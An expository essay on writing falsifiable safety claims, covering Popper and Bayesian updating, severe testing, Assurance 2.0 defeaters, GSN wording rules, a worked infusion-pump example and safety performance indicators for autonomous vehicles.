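Insurance Journal's *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for ‘Horrific Culmination’ of Failures* (2020) quotes the committee report's conclusion that the crashes did not result from any single failure or mistake. The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report after both crashes, so hindsight may have made the warnings look clearer than they were. But the simulator test and the FAA's estimate predate the second crash, so anyone who knew of them could have used them to question the new assumption.

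### How forecasters defend failed predictions

People explain away failures even when they have no company to protect. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts on politics and economics for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005. He asked 284 experts how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the experts barely did better than they would have by giving every outcome the same chance.

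Tetlock asked experts about their forecasts after the outcomes were known. Those who had been wrong often said they had almost been right. Someone who had expected Canada to break up could point to Quebec's 1995 referendum on independence, which failed by about one percentage point. Others said they had been wrong only about the timing, or that a shock from outside politics had upset a sound prediction.

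To measure how far the experts changed their minds, Tetlock had asked some of them beforehand how likely each outcome would be if their own view of the situation was correct, and how likely it would be if a rival view was correct. From their answers, he could calculate how much confidence each expert should lose. Suppose an expert is 80 per cent sure of her view, and the outcome is one she had said was four times as likely if the rival view was correct. Her confidence should then fall to 50 per cent.

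Of the change they should have made to their estimates, the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who drew on many ideas, made about 59 per cent, and "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big idea, made 19 per cent. In the example, a typical fox would end at about 62 per cent and a typical hedgehog at about 74. In some exercises, the hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong. Many experts also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had.

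Some of these excuses were reasonable, since the Quebec vote was close. But a close result should also trouble those who predicted it correctly, and Tetlock found that successful forecasters rarely said they had almost been wrong.

Engineers can usually test their excuses for a failed prediction, whereas political forecasters can't rerun a referendum to test theirs. But anyone whose claim has no date can say they were wrong only about the timing, and engineers' memories of what they predicted are no more reliable than academics'. A company that records its failure estimates before an accident can at least check what it used to believe.

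### A checklist for the new assumption

A reviewer can ask four questions when someone adds an assumption after an accident. The answers below are for the manufacturer that blames worn tubing for a patient's death.

1. **Which earlier claim turned out to be false?** The manufacturer had claimed that free flow wouldn't happen in ordinary use. If wards ordinarily keep tubing for a month, it has to withdraw that claim before it makes a narrower one about pumps with fresh tubing.
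2. **What evidence is there apart from the accident?** A laboratory could examine the tubing from the fatal pump and compare it with tubing of the same age from wards that had no trouble. If both sets are equally worn, the explanation is in doubt.
3. **What could show that the new assumption is false before anyone else is hurt?** The manufacturer could run pumps with week-old tubing and state in advance how much over-delivery would prove it wrong. It should also check whether nurses can replace tubing every week on a busy ward.
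4. **What follows for similar systems?** If worn tubing causes free flow, every pump that uses the same tubing is at risk, including those of other manufacturers. If the manufacturer says that its other models are safe, it has to name the part that makes them different, so that someone can test that part with worn tubing too.

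## Refutation or degrees of belief as the standard for safety claims

The checklist includes questions for a reviewer to ask about worn tubing, but not how much the answers should change her mind. Tetlock calculated how much evidence should change his experts' minds using Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence.

Bayes' rule suggests judging a safety claim by whether any observation could change its probability, and by how much. This differs from Popper's standard, which is whether the claim rules out any observation, and a claim can meet either standard while failing the other.

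### Bayes' rule

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A claim with a probability of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, because it is nine times as likely to be true as false. If C is the claim, ¬C its negation and E the evidence, then

P(C | E) / P(¬C | E) = P(C) / P(¬C) × P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C).

The left side is the odds on the claim after the evidence, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. People call the probability of the claim before the evidence the prior and the probability after it the posterior.

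Suppose an engineer is 90 per cent sure that her pump keeps within its free-flow limit. She could test it level with the patient, where even a bad pump usually passes, or a metre above the patient with the main valve disabled. The probabilities of passing are invented.

| Test | A good pump passes | A bad pump passes | Her confidence after a pass | Her confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
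| Level with the patient | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| One metre up | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

After a pass in the level test, the odds are 9 × 0.95/0.80, or about 10.7 to 1, which raises her probability only from 0.90 to 0.91. After a pass in the raised test, the odds are 9 × 19, or 171 to 1. After a failure there, they are 9 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.47 to 1.

The claim is the same in both rows and equally falsifiable, so Popper's criterion doesn't distinguish the two tests. A failure in the raised test also doesn't strictly refute the claim, since one in 20 good pumps fails it. But a second independent failure would lower her confidence to about 2 per cent.

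### Why an immunized claim gains nothing from success

Some defenders count every pass in favour of their claim and blame every failure on the test. Probability theory doesn't allow both. Before a test, the probability of the claim must equal the average of its two possible later values, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(C) = P(E) × P(C | E) + P(¬E) × P(C | ¬E).

Let E be a pass, and suppose a failure would not lower the probability of the claim, so that P(C | ¬E) is at least P(C). Then

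P(E) × P(C | E) = P(C) − P(¬E) × P(C | ¬E) ≤ P(C) − P(¬E) × P(C) = P(E) × P(C).

Dividing by P(E) gives P(C | E) ≤ P(C), so a pass can't raise the probability of C. Some people blamed the laboratory for the unstable cement samples on Deepwater Horizon. If they would have done so whatever the samples looked like, a stable sample should not have reassured them either.

The rise and the fall needn't be equally large. The engineer gives her pump an 86 per cent chance of passing the raised test, so a likely small rise, from 0.90 to 0.99, balances an unlikely large fall. The proof also assumes that she keeps to the probabilities she held before the test, so it doesn't rule out that someone who sincerely expected to accept a failure will change his mind when he sees one.

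### How Bayes divides the blame

Bayes' rule also gives an answer to the Duhem problem of which assumption to blame for a bad result. Suppose the raised pump delivers 30 per cent too much according to the scales. Beforehand, the engineer was 90 per cent sure of the pump and 60 per cent sure that the scales were accurate, and she considered the two independent. The result is impossible if both are fine. Suppose its probability is 0.5 otherwise.

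| Pump within its limit | Scales accurate | Probability before | Probability of the result | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| No | Yes | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| No | No | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

Her confidence in the pump falls from 0.90 to 0.78, and her confidence in the scales falls from 0.60 to 0.13, so she mostly blames the scales.

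This method comes from the philosopher Jon Dorling, who applied it in 1979 to a puzzle about the moon. Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory explained why the moon seemed to be speeding up, and astronomers celebrated. Adams later found a mistake, which meant the observations conflicted with the theory. This hardly troubled astronomers, who gave up the assumption that effects such as tidal friction were too small to matter. In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, Dorling (1982) writes that many commentators had taken such episodes as evidence of dogmatism. He argued that the astronomers were rational. Starting with probabilities of 0.9 for Newton's theory and 0.6 for the assumption, he calculated that the 0.9 should fall only to 0.897 and the 0.6 to 0.003.

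The theory lost little probability because its rivals couldn't explain the moon's motion either. Dorling assumed that only 2 per cent of them, weighted by their probability, had a chance of predicting it. The rivals' failure mattered more than the priors. When he swapped the priors, giving the theory 0.6 and the assumption 0.9, the moon's motion still counted mostly against the assumption, whose probability fell to 0.067. In the social sciences, by contrast, he thought rival theories often explain an awkward result easily. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer under capitalism, but they grew richer, which almost any rival theory could explain.

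Safety claims, like Marx's theory, usually have a rival that explains the bad result well. If the claim is "the pump keeps within its limit", the rival is "the valve leaks", which would explain an overdose. Suppose a leaking valve would produce a reading like this 90 per cent of the time, and bad scales on a good pump only 5 per cent of the time. With the same priors as before, confidence in the pump falls to 0.17 and confidence in the scales only to 0.50.

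### How a high prior protects a claim

If the engineer instead starts out 99.9 per cent sure of the pump, and the table's 0.5 for the result stays the same, she is still 99.75 per cent sure of the pump afterwards. Her arithmetic is correct, and she now gives the scales only a 0.15 per cent chance of being accurate, even though nobody has examined them. The people who thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" held a similar prior.

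No evidence can lower a prior of exactly 1, but strong enough evidence can lower any other prior, provided the believer has allowed for an alternative that predicts it. Suppose someone had been 99.9 per cent sure of Boeing's figure of one battery venting in ten million hours, and had assigned the other 0.1 per cent to a rate of one in 26,000 hours. Two ventings in 52,000 hours are about 20,000 times as likely at the higher rate, so confidence in Boeing's figure falls to about 5 per cent. This comparison favours the alternative, because one in 26,000 is the rate that, in hindsight, fits the two ventings best. But an alternative rate half as high would still reduce confidence in Boeing's figure to 7 per cent.

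Repeated failures don't always add evidence against a safety claim. If the engineer repeats her test with a fresh set of scales each time, and is 60 per cent sure of each set, three bad results lower her confidence in the pump from 0.90 to 0.78, 0.59 and 0.37. If she uses the same scales every time, it stays at 0.78 after the first result, because one fault in the scales could explain all three. To learn more, she has to check the scales separately. The crew of Deepwater Horizon similarly used the bladder effect as a single explanation for repeated bad results.

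### Severe testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks that Dorling's calculation doesn't solve the Duhem problem. In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, Mayo (1996) calls it a homework problem in which the student has to find priors that lead to the verdict scientists reached. If the theory and the assumption are exchanged throughout the calculation, the theory gets the blame instead. The calculation describes how someone with certain opinions would assign the blame, but gives no reason to hold those opinions. Some Bayesians answer that the priors plausibly describe what scientists believed at the time. Mayo accepts that they may, but says this doesn't justify the verdict.

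She proposes asking what the tests could have detected. A test is severe if the claim would very probably have failed it had the claim been false. The raised pump test is severe in this sense and the level test isn't, which we can tell without assigning the claim a prior probability.

Mayo applies the same standard to excuses. An anomaly counts against a theory only if the assumptions behind the prediction have passed severe tests. But blaming an assumption also takes a severe test, one the assumption would probably have passed if it were true. Until then, it remains an open question whether the theory or the assumption is at fault. She objects that Dorling treats the assumption about tidal friction as almost certainly false, with a probability of 0.003, when the anomaly alone showed at most that nobody could rule out an error in it. Similarly, an engineer who hasn't checked the scales can't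 yet blame either the pump or the scales. A regulator can still withhold approval while the question is open.

Bayesians can reply that severity doesn't account for how common good systems are. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, use the example of a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 10 per cent of healthy people. If 1 per cent of the population has the disease, only about 9 per cent of those who test positive are ill, but people asked to estimate this figure say 85 per cent on average. Likewise, if one valve design in 100 were good, and a test passed every good design and a tenth of the bad ones, most designs that passed would be bad. Mayo objects that people have to invent the priors for scientific theories, but a factory with records of its last 100 designs can count how many were good.

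### Assurance 2.0

Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, a safety researcher at Adelard and City St George's, University of London, use ideas from both traditions in a method for writing safety cases. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) requires evidence to distinguish a claim from its negation, called the counterclaim. A high posterior probability isn't enough, because it may only reflect a high prior. For example, the engineer who passed the level test could truthfully report 91 per cent confidence, but she was already 90 per cent confident before the test.

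They measure the weight of evidence with formulas called confirmation measures. The mathematician I. J. Good took the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, an idea that goes back to his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed

[P(E | C) − P(E | ¬C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | ¬C)],

which is near 1 for strong evidence, 0 for irrelevant evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. A pass in the level test scores 0.09, and a pass in the raised test 0.90. In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking the question informally, with answers such as "low" or "high", instead of calculating a number.

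One of their examples concerns a test oracle, the program that judges whether each test result is correct. Its developers had validated it thoroughly on the previous version of a system, but some requirements had since changed. The validation would have gone equally well whether or not the oracle could judge the new requirements, so it was no evidence that the oracle could. In another example, a report states that a system "passed N tests". Even an unreliable system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures in between, so the claim has to become "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures".

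They also separate what engineers measured from what they conclude from it. During the Second World War, American analysts counted bullet holes in returning bombers and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald noticed that the count covered only airplanes that had survived, and concluded that the missing ones had been hit in the engines, so the higher count in the fuselage didn't mean it needed armour most. Boeing's battery prediction had a similar gap, because Boeing drew a conclusion about cells in flight from what GS Yuasa knew about cells in industry.

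### Defeaters and indefeasibility

Assurance 2.0 also requires people to record defeaters, which are reasons why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case might fail. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons why the evidence doesn't support the claim. For the free-flow claim, a finding that a raised pump delivered 30 per cent too much would be a rebutting defeater, and the objection that the pump was tested only when it was level would be an undercutting one.

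Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, compare the role of defeaters to that of falsification in science. The comparison isn't exact, since a confirmed defeater normally leaves a claim unsupported rather than false. The developers then have to change the system or the argument, or show that the doubt poses negligible risk and openly accept it. They can also ask a separate team to write a countercase, a safety case for the claim that the system is unsafe. The countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

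*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) counts a safety case as finished when it is indefeasible, meaning that its developers have countered all credible doubts so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that could change the decision. The safety claim is still falsifiable, because a crash could show that the developers had missed a doubt. But developers could quickly call their case indefeasible by dismissing awkward doubts as not credible, so reviewers need to see the rejected doubts and the reasons for rejecting them.

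The number of resolved doubts, or defeaters, doesn't establish how much confidence a safety claim deserves. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a notation that would record eight resolved defeaters out of ten as 8|10. The notation doesn't define how much each resolved defeater should add to confidence, and the two still unresolved could be the ones that matter.

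### Putting a number on the whole case

Once a safety case has survived these checks, Bloomfield and Rushby allow a probability estimate for the top-level claim. They used to calculate it by multiplying the probabilities of the claims beneath it, or by adding up the doubts about those claims. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each of seven components.

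In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either method for general use, because the results are always very low and mostly don't reflect how the argument works. Their new method takes into account why each claim is in the argument. If testing and code analysis address the same concern in different ways, having both should raise confidence, but multiplication lowers it.

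The main critics of such numbers are Graydon and Holloway, the NASA researchers who questioned the evidence for software standards. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), they examined 12 methods and got implausible results from each by altering its inventors' own examples. In one example, a system was considered safe if its designers had eliminated every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence that the list was complete from 99.9 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90 per cent to 86 per cent.

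Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they would reject the argument with the hopeless list before calculating anything. That answers this example well, but it means that the protection comes from the reviewers' judgement and not from the number. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that numbers can mislead, as when managers relied on estimates of the risk to Challenger despite their engineers' worries about its seals. But words can mislead too, and officials' different readings of "fair chance" contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion.

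In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) like much of Assurance 2.0 but object that a probability doesn't show how much the person who assigned it knew. They would label each claim true, false or uncertain, and treat a conclusion as uncertain whenever the reason for drawing it is in doubt. In their example, software finds as many cracks in photographs as human experts do. But experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure itself, so the claim that the software matches them stays uncertain. They haven't yet tested the method on real cases.

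Other problems are more practical. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes Assurance 2.0 as hard to maintain when developers update software continually. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that AI can now generate coherent safety documents that nobody understands. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain and challenge the safety argument themselves.

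### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and an assessor can rarely justify so much detail. She may be able to defend only one statement, such as "I am 95 per cent sure that this software has no critical faults". In conservative Bayesian inference, she considers all the priors that fit her statement and uses the most pessimistic result, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) credits the method to Bishop and colleagues and says it is meant to prevent dangerously optimistic claims.

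Suppose the software runs for *n* hours without a critical failure, and the assessor wants the probability that it will run for another 10*n*. The most pessimistic prior puts the remaining 5 per cent on a fault that causes a failure about once in 4*n* hours. Such a fault is rare enough to escape the test and common enough to appear later. It would stay hidden for *n* hours with a probability of about 0.78, so the answer is at least

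(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.78¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.78) ≈ 0.964.

Rushby's argument for approving a new airliner a few months at a time rests on this kind of reasoning. But the assessor's 95 per cent confidence would have justified an answer of at least 0.95 without any test. The clean record added only 1.4 percentage points, so the answer depends almost entirely on whether her starting confidence was justified.

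*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out that whether a prior is conservative depends on the observations, the statistical model and the claim. An assessor therefore can't pick one pessimistic prior and assume that it will be conservative in every assessment.

### What each standard misses

A regulator who asked only for a high probability would reward companies for claiming less. "The pump never over-delivers by more than 50 per cent" is at least as probable as the same claim with a 10 per cent limit, and "the pump may over-deliver" is almost certain. Popper made this point against treating high probability as the aim of science. The claim that the pump may over-deliver fails his standard because it rules nothing out. Nobody can work out a likelihood ratio for it either, because that requires saying what evidence to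 expect if the claim is false, and it can't be false.

Unlike Popper's standard, likelihood ratios reveal when a good claim has been tested weakly, as in the level test. They also let evidence count for or against claims that no observation could strictly contradict, such as Böhme's warning that every sufficiently large program has exploitable flaws. If years of determined searching found no flaws in many large programs, the warning would become less probable without being refuted.

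Bayes' rule can't stop people from choosing convenient probabilities. After a bad reading, an engineer testing a pump can decide that she never trusted the scales, or that good pumps often give such readings, and her calculation will still be consistent. Popper's rules of method limit this by requiring her to say beforehand which result would make her give up the safety claim.

She can do both before the raised test. She writes down that she will withdraw the claim if the pump over-delivers by more than 10 per cent, unless a check with a known weight shows that the scales were wrong. She also writes down that a bad pump would pass one time in 20. If a colleague doubts that figure, the two of them can damage the valves of 40 pumps, run the same test and count how many pass.

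## Guidance on writing claims that can be checked

If a claim is too vague for any result to contradict it, an engineer cannot say in advance which result would make her withdraw it. Standards bodies and engineering societies publish wording rules that help make claims more definite, but an author can follow most of them and still write a claim that no result could contradict.

### The rules

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagrams put each claim in its own box. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025), a version of the notation that computers can process, defines a claim as a proposition its author asserts "that is a true or false statement". The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* has a similar rule and adds that the statement should be unambiguous.

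Tim Kelly, the York safety-case researcher, developed a six-step method for building safety arguments, which SCSC includes in its GSN standard. The author (1) writes a claim, (2) defines the terms and context it depends on, (3) chooses a way to support it, (4) states the basis for that choice, and (5) writes the smaller claims that follow from it. She repeats these steps until evidence can support each claim directly, then (6) cites that evidence. The second step helps most with testability because it requires the author to say what her words mean.

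SCSC's 2018 edition lists 14 words that are "essentially meaningless" unless the author defines them in verifiable terms, including "appropriate", "effective", "often" and "timely". Two others, "normal" and "envelope", appear in the Boeing pilot's claim that MCAS operated "way outside the normal operating envelope".

SCSC would put one claim in each box, splitting "the design accommodates common-cause and common-mode faults" in two so that a test can refute one half without starting an argument about the other. It also warns that readers can understand the same word differently. If "a warning light shall flash momentarily", a British reader expects a brief flash, while an American may expect the light to flash soon. A light that started at once and flashed for a minute would break the requirement only on the British reading. Authors should avoid "all" and "every" where the evidence doesn't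 support them, and also avoid claims as weak as "some hazards have been identified", which are true but useless.

SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) mentions minor rewording for clarity but no change to these rules. The main addition relevant to testability is a set of symbols for challenges. A critic can draw a dashed arrow from an objection to the claim it attacks, and put a cross through the claim if the objection succeeds. The new edition, SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), calls it "essential good practice" to evaluate an argument critically while writing, approving and maintaining it.

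ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, an international standard for requirements, tells authors to avoid loopholes and terms that nobody can verify, much as INCOSE's guide does.

Another international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, covers assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. Its part on how to structure them, *Systems and software engineering* (2022), sets no requirements for the quality of their contents, but it gives five examples of claims. One is that a memory board fails less than once in 1,000 years. By the rule of three, a combined 3,000 years of failure-free operation across many boards would support this claim. Other examples give a date limit for how long a claim applies or a maximum yearly probability of a hazard.

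The last example, "All hazards are considered appropriately managed by safety panel", has the same fault as "we believe the risk is low", because it describes the panel's opinion. No accident could refute it, though meeting minutes could if they showed that the panel thought otherwise.

ISO/IEC/IEEE also defines an assurance case as one that provides a "sound" argument, meaning a valid argument with only true premises, so its conclusion must be true. Taken literally, this definition means that the Nimrod's safety case wasn't an assurance case, and that no assurance case has ever had a false top-level claim. The second statement is true by definition, so it isn't evidence of how reliable these documents are.

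### Why grammar isn't enough

The sentence "The system is acceptably safe" has a subject and a verb, makes a single claim and contains none of SCSC's 14 words. Suppose one patient in a hospital with 500 pumps receives an overdose in a year. One reviewer may think this contradicts the claim and another may not, without either misreading it. They can agree that the claim must be either true or false and still not agree on any observation that would settle the question.

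SCSC's worked example, an invented factory press, has the same difficulty lower in the argument. One claim is that the hazard of operators catching their hands in the drive machinery is "sufficiently mitigated". This rests partly on the claim that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts, which anyone could check by looking. But the claim about the cage rests in turn on "Design of press provides adequate protection features", backed by an inspection report. The claims become vaguer closer to the evidence, although Kelly's method is supposed to make them more specific. If an inspector found a gap in the cage, the author would have to give up the claim about the cage but could still call the protection adequate.

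*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* gives a better example, "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use", and defines each term. "Infusion pump" means the device in the design document, as shipped to wholesalers. "Routine use" means use that follows the user's guide, for the conditions listed in the treatment guidelines. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable under a named guidance document.

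These definitions make the claim refutable, because a critic could find a cheap safeguard that the manufacturer left out. But unless the guidance document also sets an upper limit on risk, no number of overdoses would refute the claim, because the definition only compares the cost of precautions with their benefit. The manufacturer could also exclude any overdose in which a nurse departed from the user's guide, even through an everyday slip.

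### Rewriting a claim in eight steps

Suppose a manufacturer starts with "The pump is acceptably safe." The table fixes one element at a time. All the details are invented.

| Element fixed | Wording | What now counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Model B pumps with software 4.1 … | Nothing yet, but the manufacturer can't decide after a failure which models it meant. |
| Environment | … used on adult wards, including while staff move patients … | Nothing yet, but it can't call moving a patient abnormal. |
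| Harm | … do not deliver too much of a drug … | A pump empties a whole bag into a patient in a minute. |
| Measure | … in any hour, compared with the programmed volume … | A pump runs at double speed for an hour and then stops for an hour, so the daily total looks right. |
| Threshold | … by more than 10 per cent … | A pump delivers 15 per cent too much in an hour. |
| Period | … in more than 10 of their first million hours of use … | An eleventh hour above the threshold. |
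| Method of observation | … according to a scale on each bag hook … | Free flow that the pump's own log doesn't show. |
| Who decides | … with hospital engineers ruling on disputed readings. | A reading that the manufacturer blames on the scale, if the engineers find the scale accurate. |

The revised claim reads: "Model B pumps with software 4.1, used on adult wards, including while staff move patients, deliver more than 10 per cent above the programmed volume in at most 10 of their first million hours of use. A scale on each bag hook measures what they deliver, and hospital engineers rule on disputed readings." If 500 pumps each run for 2,000 hours a year, they will reach a million hours in one year, and everyone will then know whether the claim was true.

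After the sixth step, a single bad hour no longer refutes the claim. The manufacturer presumably expects a few bad hours in a million, so it couldn't honestly promise none. In exchange for the weaker claim, readers get a date by which it will have passed or failed.

The claim is about a finite record, so an eleventh bad hour contradicts it, whereas the claim that a valve has a 1 per cent chance of failing needed a rule for rejecting it. But luck still affects whether the manufacturer keeps its promise. If its pumps really average 10 bad hours per million, the chance of an eleventh is about 42 per cent. If they average five, it is about 1.4 per cent. The manufacturer should therefore promise a limit well above the number it expects, and a buyer should realise that it probably has.

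Those percentages assume that bad hours occur independently. One leaking valve that nobody noticed overnight could produce 11 bad hours, which would refute the claim as worded. If the manufacturer thinks this is unfair, it can count faulty pumps instead of hours, but it has to say so before the year begins.

Someone also has to decide how to count hours with no reading. If hospitals count them as good hours, they repeat the mistake of NASA's analysts, who treated flights with no record of foam loss as if no foam had been lost. Leaving those hours out of the million is safer, provided that the scales don't tend to fail when something else is going wrong.

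### Reviewing claims in practice

SCSC bases its list of common wording mistakes on engineers' experience of writing GSN arguments and gives no figures for how often the mistakes occur. It reports that reviewers often struggle to find the argument, and compares the search to "industrial archaeology". Reviewers can then spend whole rounds of comments on presentation, which leaves less time to ask what would show that a claim is false.

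Length makes this worse. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, note that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They tested whether language models could do some of the reviewing. They collected published, human-written GSN cases from healthcare, cars and computing, converted the diagrams into structured text, and gave the text to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

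Each model reviewed the cases against four criteria from the GSN standard:

- **Comprehension:** can a reader find each claim and the evidence for it?
- **Syntax:** is the argument free of circular reasoning, unsupported claims and stray evidence?
- **Expressive sufficiency:** is the wording complete, unambiguous and understandable?
- **Criticism and defeat:** do the premises together justify the conclusion, and what could undermine them?

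The models scored each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed), listed the problems they found and suggested repairs. The researchers tried three kinds of prompt: a plain description of the task, one that added step-by-step instructions, and one that also included a finished review as an example. They measured how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. But the models sometimes made things up or wrote comments too general to help the author, so Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews.

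All four models are old, and newer ones are much stronger, so this is weak evidence about what a model can do today. The measures are also a poor guide to whether a claim can be tested. A review can be coherent and informative and still miss half the defects. Although the third criterion covers ambiguity, none of the four criteria requires the reviewer to name an observation that would refute a claim.

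Researchers could test whether a model can spot uncheckable claims by taking a set of checkable ones, removing the threshold or the time limit from half of them, and counting how many altered claims the model finds and how many intact ones it wrongly flags. They could give human reviewers the same set for comparison. A model that did well would be useful even if it knew little about the systems the claims describe, since noticing that a claim has no threshold takes much less expertise than choosing the right threshold.

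### What precision costs

The rewritten claim covers much less than "the pump is acceptably safe". It leaves out pumps that deliver too little, alarms that fail to sound, and infections at the infusion site. The insulin pump in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* needs separate claims about blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. A manufacturer could satisfy the over-delivery claim while its pumps harmed patients in other ways.

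This tempts writers to put whatever is easiest to check at the top of the argument. SCSC calls this "jumping ahead". In its example, an author claims that the machinery has interlocks, when the reader needs to know whether the risk from a hazard has fallen. An inspector can quickly confirm that the interlocks are there, but they may not work or may guard against the wrong thing.

When an author lacks the evidence for a claim, SCSC advises making it less specific or bounding it more carefully, then revising every larger claim that relied on it. Bounding is usually better because it keeps the claim easy to refute. For example, an author who has tested only one kind of tubing can write "with tubing set T, over-delivery stays below 10 per cent" instead of "over-delivery is generally low", which is hard to refute. If she narrows this claim but leaves "safe with all tubing" at the top of the argument,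 anyone who reads only the top won't see the gap.

People can also meet a numerical target in ways that defeat its purpose. Engineers who have to keep over-delivery below 10 per cent could set the pump to always deliver slightly too little, so the claim would pass but patients would get less of the drug than their doctors ordered. Code coverage, the share of a program that runs during testing, appears in another of ISO/IEC/IEEE's example claims and has the same problem. Programmers can raise it with tests that run the code without checking whether the answers are right. A second claim, in these cases about under-delivery or wrong answers, makes such tricks easier to catch.

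Finally, "10 in a million" sounds like a measurement even if somebody guessed it. The AEC's advisers kept numbers out of the reactor rules for this reason, but it is better to keep the number and say where it came from. If Boeing had said only that a 787 battery was "unlikely" to vent, its mistake would have been harder to expose.

### A broad claim at the top

One reply is that an author can still use "safe" in the top-level claim, as INCOSE allows for high-level requirements, if an explicit argument connects it to testable claims underneath. SCSC agrees that an author can leave "safe" undefined there, because the argument below supplies the meaning. This helps because a broad claim reminds everyone what they wanted to know, which a narrow claim about over-delivery on adult wards doesn't do.

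However, testable claims at the bottom of an argument don't necessarily make the top claim testable. Connecting a claim to two smaller ones in a GSN diagram means that the larger claim is true if both smaller ones are, but not that it is false if one of them fails. If the press's cage has a gap, the press may still be safe because it stops whenever a hand comes near. The gap removes some of the support for "the press is acceptably safe" without contradicting it, so a determined author could keep the larger claim even as the smaller ones fail one after another.

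Letting the argument define "safe" causes a different problem. Suppose the argument covers only over-delivery, and a pump electrocutes a nurse. Her death counts against the claim if "safe" has its ordinary meaning, and it also shows that the argument missed a hazard. But it doesn't count against the claim if "safe" means whatever the argument covers. Most readers would assume the ordinary meaning, but a manufacturer facing a lawsuit might use the narrower one.

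Smaller claims can also fail to support the larger claim above them when a word changes meaning between levels. SCSC gives the example of "software", which might mean one application in one box and a whole embedded system in another. A test of the application could then seem to support a claim about the whole system. Rushby considers it critical that the people who write a smaller claim and the people who rely on it understand it the same way, and he found that neither GSN nor its main alternative fully ensures this.

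The reply is right about where a broad claim belongs, but the author has to do more than link it to smaller claims. She should say which smaller claims are indispensable, so that if any of them fails, the top-level claim is withdrawn until someone repairs the argument. Safety performance indicators are one way to do this while the system is in service. She should also say what would refute the broad claim itself, such as more than two serious injuries from any cause in the first million hours of use. If a third serious injury occurs in that period and every smaller claim still looks true, the manufacturer has to conclude that the pump isn't acceptably safe and find out what the argument left out.

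## Safety performance indicators as refutation conditions fixed in advance

A limit such as "no more than two serious injuries in the first million hours" can refute a claim only if someone keeps count and everyone has agreed what happens at three. Developers of automated vehicles call this arrangement a safety performance indicator (SPI). It comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, whose third edition is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). The standard requires developers to write a safety case and to attach SPIs to its claims. (AI developers also set thresholds before testing a model, though for what the model can do.)

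### A measured value, a threshold and a claim

Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to UL 4600, developed a definition of safety performance indicators (SPIs) with Aaron Kane. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* defines an SPI as a measured value combined with a threshold and tied to a particular claim in the safety case. When the value crosses the threshold, the claim counts as false.

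For the claim that the driverless shuttle stops in at least 9,990 of every 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, the measured value is the number of failures in each batch of 10,000, and the threshold is ten. If the count exceeds ten, the company has to find out what the safety case got wrong.

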